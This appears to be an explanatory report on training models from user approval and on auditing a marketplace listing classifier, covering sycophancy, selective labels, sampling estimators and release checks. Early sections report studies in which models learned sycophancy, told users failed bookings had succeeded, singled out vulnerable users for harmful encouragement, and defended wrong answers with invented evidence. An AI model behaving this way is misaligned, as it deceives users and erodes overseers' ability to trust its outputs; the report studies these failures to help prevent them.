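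The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published a test that removes only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which compares results from groups of users given different versions. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers and released it. The release finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of the 27th and began restoring the previous version the next day.

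OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing.

Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta separates the effect of user approval more clearly. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to a predicted heart from the user. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

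| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart at the end of a chat, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. Since only one reply in 1,000 normally gets a heart, the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. That gain seems too small to justify a 16% lower helpfulness score, though the score is also an imperfect measure because it comes from a model that predicts expert ratings.

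A model can also learn to treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used KTO to train small models on ratings from simulated users. One model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users could not see the error. In simulated therapy, where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while giving the rest sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it would.

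Other studies suggest that real users can approve of responses that may be bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, the more serious cases had above-average rates of thumbs up. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more trust in the ability and morality of a sycophantic model.

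User feedback may push models towards flattery only to a limited extent, however. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 398 people discuss policy or write emails with one of four versions of an assistant. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing back, it answered accurately 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. People found it less respectful and less satisfying, but they didn't rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions any higher than the ordinary one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice improved accuracy on average despite measurable sycophancy, and found little sign that users' choices push models towards a more harmful kind.

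These results show that approval can rise while quality falls, so a company can't use approval to check whether training on approval has worked. They don't establish that every model trained this way becomes a flatterer.

### Why acceptance is not correctness

Another problem besides sycophancy is that people accept errors they can't see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards meant to imitate human judgement. They then paid people to judge the models' work, allowing three minutes for each answer to a question about a long text and ten minutes for each program.

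Training raised approval by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions and 14 points on the programs, but correctness hardly changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers the judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one of the rewards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that the judges wrote. The judges earned more for correct decisions, so indifference doesn't explain the result. Most users have less time and less reason to check answers than these judges did.

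### Testing the remedies

Waiting for the outcome has the best experimental support. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping assistant. For one, a simulated customer judged the assistant straight after the conversation. For the other, the customer first saw a simulated result, such as whether the television they had bought had the resolution they needed. The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people:

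| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings didn't distinguish between the two, although one left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The purchases were hypothetical, and people chose from a few fixed questions, so the size of the effect may differ in a real shop. The marketplace could measure real outcomes by recording whether buyers return an item because it didn't match its description. But if returns take three weeks, the company can't retrain on them every few hours, and the returns will reflect an older version of the model.

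Expert checks also help, but only if the company acts on them. OpenAI's testers noticed something that its metrics did not show, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Experts also need enough time and information, which the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment lacked. Using a second language model as the expert is cheaper. GitHub uses one to provide the reward for its edit-prediction model, and people regularly revise the criteria. GitHub still rejected nearly thirty candidates in 2025 before one did well enough with real users to replace the version from May. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, a checking model removed the worst conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped giving users false information about bookings but began to discourage them from booking.

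Combining several rewards does not reliably protect helpfulness or safety. Meta's reward included both, and both scores fell as the weight on hearts increased. In a weighted sum, enough hearts can offset a less helpful answer. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would prevent this, but they didn't test it. A marketplace could similarly give no reward for an accepted draft that makes any claim the seller's data don't support.

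A company can also limit how much a model changes in each release. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release, and Meta penalised its models for moving too far from the original. Neither measure prevented reward hacking. OpenAI's experience suggests testing changes together, since each of its own had looked harmless alone.

When releases are small and frequent, the company can miss a gradual decline if it compares each version only with the one before. If each release made a model 0.1 percentage points less accurate, too little for a test to detect, one release every five hours would lower accuracy by about 14 points in a month. The company should also compare each version with a fixed one from several months earlier.

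### Where this feedback works

Learning from acceptance works best when users can judge an output well, soon and with little effort. Code completion comes close to this. The programmer knows what they meant to write, sees the suggestion at once and can accept it with one key, though a hidden bug may take weeks to appear. Approving an agent's command takes one click, but people let most of the planted dangerous commands through, so their approvals would make poor labels.

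The company also needs enough reactions. If a new model wrote the drafts for half of the marketplace's 10,000 daily listings and sellers accepted about 20% of drafts, the marketplace could measure a change in acceptance to within about 1.6 percentage points in one day. If the reaction were as rare as Meta's heart, the marketplace could only place a 10% improvement somewhere between 1% and 19%, even after 200 days and a million drafts from each model.

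Finally, the person giving feedback should want the output to be right. Nearly every seller will object to a blocked listing, whether or not the handbag is fake, so an objection is weak evidence that the classifier was wrong. A reviewer's own decision is a better label, especially if they made it before seeing the model's answer.

The marketplace can therefore learn tone and length from the drafts that sellers accept, but it should not learn facts that way, because a seller may be glad to accept "genuine leather" without knowing whether it is true. Returns can correct that kind of mistake at the cost of a refund. If a draft gives the wrong dose for a food supplement, a buyer could be harmed before anyone returns the product, so someone qualified should check those drafts before they go on the site.

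## Checking unreviewed cases and retraining on reviewed ones

On a day when the marketplace escalates 1,200 of its 10,000 listings, it learns the right answer for those 1,200, but it finds out about mistakes among the other 8,800 only if somebody complains. The labels it collects for retraining are also skewed, because the system picked the escalated listings for being doubtful. Reviewing a random sample of the unreviewed listings helps with both problems.

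### Selective labels and feedback loops

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies data in which past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. In bail cases, for example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them, and judges don't release people at random. An algorithm that does well on released defendants could therefore do badly on those kept in jail.

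*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem with loans. A lender can use its records to work out what would have happened under stricter rules, but not under more lenient ones, because it only knows who repaid the loans it made. Similarly, if a new classifier would publish 100 listings that the old one blocked, no buyer received those goods, so the sales records are consistent with anything from 0 to 100 extra mistakes. Unlike the lender, the marketplace can still check these cases, because a reviewer can examine a blocked listing without publishing it.

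When nobody can check the unreviewed cases, differences between decision-makers help a little. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the defendants a lenient judge released and let the algorithm detain more of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to appear in court with how many of those released by the stricter judge do. The comparison is fair only if both judges get similar cases.

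Selective labels do more damage when a model retrains on them, because its decisions then shape what it learns. In *Closed-Loop Intelligence*, Hulten (2019) gives the example of a program that wrongly hides a popular command. People stop using the command because they can't see it, and the model learns from the drop in use that the command should be hidden.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that this kind of retraining can end up as far from the right model as the model's settings allow. In terms of loans, their example has a model that accepts only a tenth of applicants, although all of them would repay. Every accepted applicant repays, so retraining keeps reinforcing the model's rule. If the same training used outcomes for all applicants, the model would accept everyone. They propose keeping rejected applicants in the training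 data, assuming a range for each one's chance of repaying, and training for the worst case in that range. In a simulated lending task, the results came close to those from training with every label.

In his 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how the payments company Stripe ran into this problem with a fraud model. The model blocked every payment that scored above 50. A year later, Stripe trained a successor in the same way, and it did much worse, first in tests and then in use. A blocked payment never produces a complaint from the cardholder, so the frauds that the first model caught were missing from the second model's training data. Fraudsters also change tactics, but Manapat says this didn't cause such a large drop.

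Stripe's first fix was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked, and to count each one as 20. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50 and would normally be blocked. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through and 4,000 prove fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

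Letting fraud through costs money, so Stripe then released more payments near the threshold and very few with the highest scores. But a released payment that had a one in 10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments in Stripe's accuracy figures, so the figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

### Auditing the listings nobody reviewed

Suppose the marketplace hires extra reviewers for a day to check 500 of the 8,800 unreviewed listings, drawn at random from both the published and the blocked ones. They find 6 wrong decisions, so the estimated error rate is 1.2%, or about 106 errors a day.

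With so few errors, the interval around that estimate is wide. For *k* errors in *n* checks, a good 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

(*k* + *z*²/2) ÷ (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* ÷ (*n* + *z*²) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

with *z* = 1.96. This gives 0.55% to 2.6%, or roughly 50 to 230 errors a day. The number in the marketplace's cost table was 99. The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.2% to 2.2%, which is too low when a sample contains only a few errors.

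The 500 checks cost $250 and correct six mistakes worth $30, so an audit is worthwhile only for the information it provides. Checking 50 listings a day for ten days would estimate the average over that period about as precisely, but the company would be slower to notice a sudden problem.

If the reviewers had found no errors, the true rate could still be above zero. With a true error rate of *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is called the rule of three. After 500 checks with no errors, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.6%, or 53 errors a day. Meta publishes estimates of how often people see content that breaks its rules, but for the rarest violations it gives only an upper limit.

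The people doing the audit make mistakes too. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, show why false alarms matter most when errors are rare. Let *r* be the share of wrong decisions that the checkers catch and *f* the share of right decisions that they mark as wrong. Then

measured rate = *r* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

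true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

If the marketplace's checkers catch 90% of wrong decisions and mark 0.5% of right ones as wrong, a measured error rate of 1.2% means a true rate of about 0.8%, or 69 errors a day instead of 106. At a true rate of 0.1%, even a 0.1% false alarm rate means that about half of the violations checkers report are false alarms. The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second checker review every listing the first marks as wrong, since there will be only a handful. This won't catch errors the first checker missed.

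### Checking more where errors are likelier

A simple random sample spends most of its checks on very safe listings. The company can instead sample each confidence band separately and multiply each result by the size of the band. The estimate is most precise when the number of checks in a band is proportional to

(listings in the band) × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the band's expected error rate. For the marketplace's three unreviewed bands, 500 checks might turn out like this:

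| Expected error rate | Listings | Checked | Found wrong | Each check counts as | Estimated errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 7,000 | 260 | 1 | 26.9 | 27 |
| 3% | 1,200 | 140 | 4 | 8.6 | 34 |
| 7% | 600 | 100 | 7 | 6.0 | 42 |
| **All** | 8,800 | 500 | 12 | – | 103 |

The expected margin of error falls from about 81 errors a day to about 65. A simple random sample would need about 785 checks to match that margin.

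The safest band is still worth checking, even though 260 checks turned up only one mistake. It contains the classifier's most confident mistakes, which no other routine check would find. Without these checks, the company's estimate for 7,000 listings would rest on the classifier's own output.

Dobi and colleagues describe a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It measures the share of views, rather than the share of items, that go to content that breaks policy. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant so that every item can be selected. The system then weights each sampled item by one over its chance of selection, so an outdated risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The marketplace could also count views, since a counterfeit that 10,000 buyers see probably does more harm than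 one nobody sees.

Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review, and checks the model's labels against people's before using it for a policy. The marketplace could do the same, but a language model that makes the same mistakes as the classifier would miss the errors the audit is meant to find.

### Combining the audit with predictions

The company already has a prediction for every unreviewed listing, namely the classifier's estimate of its own chance of error. Prediction-powered inference uses these predictions and corrects them with the audit:

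estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (actual result − prediction) for the checked cases

Suppose the classifier predicts an average error rate of 0.8% for all 8,800 listings and 0.7% for the 500 in the simple random audit. Reviewers find that the actual rate among the 500 is 1.2%, so the predictions for those listings were 0.5 percentage points too low. Adding 0.5 points to the prediction for all 8,800 gives an estimate of 1.3%, or about 114 errors a day.

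Bad predictions don't bias this estimate. As *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains, the two sets of predictions have the same expected average because the checked cases come from the same population, so any error in the predictions cancels out. The interval gets narrower only if the predictions are close to the individual results. For rare errors they usually aren't, because a listing with a 7% chance of error is either right or wrong. Even if the marketplace knew each band's exact error rate, adding the predictions to a simple random audit would reduce the checks needed by only about 3%, compared with 36% for sampling by band.

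Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine the two ideas. Each case *i* has a prediction *f*ᵢ and a chance *π*ᵢ that a person will label it. If *y*ᵢ is the right answer, the estimate for *n* cases is

(1/*n*) Σ [*f*ᵢ + (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) × *s*ᵢ ÷ *π*ᵢ]

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the case and 0 if not. The best *π*ᵢ is proportional to how far off the prediction is likely to be.

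They tested the method on a survey about Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election. To reach the same precision, it needed over 85% fewer answers than a random sample without predictions, and about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference with random sampling. The marketplace should expect smaller savings, because people's backgrounds predict their politics much better than anything predicts a rare mistake.

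The saving depends on good uncertainty scores. If a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, that case is very unlikely to be selected, and it gets a very large weight if someone checks it. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix in some uniform sampling, but their method still did worse than uniform sampling when they used a model trained on only ten examples and never updated it. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes the same weakness, and Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address it by learning the sampling rule from data. Wu (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, updates the choice after every label, but found that simpler methods were still sometimes more efficient. Three bands are enough for a first audit.

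Companies also tend to check audit results every day and stop once they like the answer, which makes an ordinary 95% interval wrong more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid whenever the company stops. In a test that used three language models' predictions to estimate how many news headlines were misinformation, the method needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the next best method. Misinformation made up 55% of those headlines, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on errors as rare as the marketplace's.

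### Retraining on a skewed set of labels

Retraining on labels from everyday use, which Andersen and Maalej call continuous learning, can go wrong when most of those labels come from escalated cases, because those cases aren't typical. The marketplace's classifier is wrong on 27% of the 1,200 escalated listings but only 4.2% of all listings.

Suppose 2,400 listings a day contain the word "vintage". The classifier escalates 400 of them, of which 200 are counterfeit, and publishes the other 2,000, nearly all of them genuine. A model trained only on the escalated listings would learn that a "vintage" listing has a 50% chance of being counterfeit, when the true figure is about 8%. It would then block or escalate many harmless listings that the original classifier correctly published.

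Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each example's training loss by its chance of selection:

total loss = Σ (loss on example *i* ÷ *π*ᵢ)

Every doubtful listing went to a reviewer, so each escalated example counts as 1. In the simple random audit, each of the 8,800 others had a 500 in 8,800 chance of selection, so each audited example counts as 17.6. The same weights correct the measured error rate:

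| | Labels | Wrong | Weight | Weighted labels | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,200 | 320 | 1 | 1,200 | 320 |
| Audited | 500 | 6 | 17.6 | 8,800 | 106 |
| **Total** | 1,700 | 326 | – | 10,000 | 426 |

Without weights, the classifier appears to be wrong on 19% of listings (326 of 1,700). With them, the estimate is 4.3%.

The drawback is more random variation, because a few examples have a lot of influence. One mislabelled audit example does as much damage as 17.6 mislabelled escalated ones. A common rule of thumb for the loss of precision, which Pinterest also uses, is Kish's effective sample size:

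(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² ÷ (1,200 × 1² + 500 × 17.6²) ≈ 641

So the 1,700 labels are worth roughly 641 random ones for training. (For the overall error rate they do better than that, because reviewers checked every escalated listing and that part of the estimate has no sampling error.)

Collecting more escalated labels barely improves the model on ordinary listings, so the company needs to label more ordinary listings. If it audited 50 listings a day for ten days, it would have 12,000 escalated labels with a weight of 1 and 500 audited labels with a weight of 176. The effective sample size would be about 645.

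Capping the weights increases the effective sample size but brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 5, the effective sample size rises from 641 to about 1,000, and the escalated listings make up 32% of the total weight instead of 12%. The company can try several caps and keep the one whose model performs best on a random test set.

Weighting can't make up for cases that had no chance of selection, such as listings in the safest band if the company never audited it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues more generally that standard corrections for skewed samples often fail on selective labels.

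### Releasing a new version

Before a retrained classifier replaces the old one, the company should run both on a fixed test set of randomly drawn listings that neither has trained on. It should also record which rules were in force when each label was assigned. Suppose the marketplace bans homemade herbal remedies, and 20 of its 1,000 test listings are remedies with the old label "allowed". A classifier that followed the new rule perfectly would be marked wrong on all 20. Reviewers should relabel the affected listings before the company scores both classifiers.

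*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that experts maintain in this way, with every label tied to a fixed version of the policy. The set deliberately includes many rare and borderline items, so it can show whether a new model version has lost an ability, but it can't measure the everyday error rate. The marketplace would benefit from a small expert set as well as the random one. It should also draw a new random sample every few months, since a fixed set slowly stops resembling what sellers post.

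A test set of 1,000 is too small to detect modest improvements, so the next step is to run both versions on live listings while acting only on the old version's answers. With two classes, the versions can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. If they disagree on 300 of a day's 10,000 listings, reviewers can check all 300 for $150, without seeing which version gave which answer. If the new version is right on 180 and the old version on 120, the new version would have made 60 fewer mistakes that day.

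This comparison has to cover all the listings. The escalated ones are those on which the old version had low confidence, so a new version with low confidence on different listings would look better on them even if it were no better overall.

Running the new version silently doesn't show how sellers will react to it. To find out, the company can let the new version make decisions for a small, random group of sellers. It should assign each seller, rather than each listing, to one version, because a seller whose listing is blocked may otherwise repost it and get the other version. At a very large scale, labelling enough items for every such experiment becomes too slow and expensive. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu and O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a cheaper substitute that Pinterest uses.

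Replacing the old version can also remove protection that nobody knew it provided. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict nearly every resident's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors have been able to see version 3 since about 2013, and the training data for version 4 come from 2013 to 2018. If doctors prevented admissions among patients whom version 3 flagged, those patients look safer in the data than they would be without the extra care. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, therefore suggest showing doctors the higher of the two versions' scores, which makes the predictions slightly less accurate. They didn't measure the size of the effect. In the marketplace, counterfeiters may have given up on a kind of fake that the old classifier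 always blocked, and a new classifier trained on few examples of it might let it through.

The Scottish study also shows that a summary score can understate an improvement. From version 3 to version 4, the AUROC rose only from 0.781 to 0.799, but version 4's 50,000 highest-ranked people included about 4,000 more who later had an emergency admission or died than version 3's did.

Every release needs a new escalation threshold. A score of 0.90 from the new classifier may not mean what it meant from the old one. At the old threshold, a more confident classifier would send fewer listings to reviewers whether or not it made fewer mistakes. The company should set the new threshold using the weighted labels from both the queue and the audit, because the queue alone contains no listings that scored above the old threshold.

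Finally, the company should keep the old classifier and its threshold ready, and decide in advance what would make it switch back, such as an audited error rate above 2%. Before acting on an alarm, it is worth having experts recheck the few cases that contribute most to it, as Pinterest does, because a handful of labelling mistakes can look like a sudden rise in errors. Switching back doesn't undo decisions already made, so the company should also rerun the old version on every case the bad release decided and have people review those where the two disagree.

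### What override rates and queue lengths show

The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer overrules the model. It is easy to collect, but it depends on the threshold as much as on the model. With perfect reviewers, the same classifier would have an override rate of 35% if the marketplace escalated the riskiest 700 listings, 27% if it escalated 1,200, and 20% if it escalated 1,800.

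The override rate also depends on the reviewers. If they were wrong on 10% of the 1,200 escalated listings, they would overrule the classifier on 376 of them (31%), and 88 of those overrides would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A falling override rate could mean that the model has improved, or that tired reviewers have started to agree with it. The planted test cases in the review queue help distinguish between these two explanations.

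A shrinking queue is just as ambiguous. If the classifier's scores drift upwards by 0.06, the 15% band moves above the threshold and the queue falls from 1,200 to 700. The number of mistakes that nobody reviews rises from 99 to 174 a day, though a manager might take the shorter queue as progress.

A random audit of all unreviewed listings would need about 4,000 checks before the drift and 4,000 after it to detect that change reliably, because the error rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.9%. Among listings that score just above the threshold, between 0.90 and 0.95, the error rate would rise from 7% to 15%, which takes only about 240 checks each time to detect. A company that watches its queue length should therefore keep auditing listings in that range.

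Complaints are useful for finding new problems but are a poor measure of how common those problems are. Hulten notes that everyone looks at their inbox but many people never open their junk folder, so users report spam that gets through much more often than real messages that the filter hides. In the marketplace, the imbalance is probably reversed, since blocked sellers are more likely to complain than people who unknowingly bought a fake. At Pinterest, the share of views that go to policy-breaking content is only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports.

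A better measure of the whole system is the daily cost of reviews and remaining errors. The 1,200 reviews cost $600, and the 106 missed errors estimated from the simple random audit cost $530, for a total of $1,130, with an interval of roughly $850 to $1,750. If the planted cases show that reviewers are wrong on 10% of escalated listings, the company should add $600 for another 120 errors. Neither figure includes the audit, which adds $250 on the days it runs.
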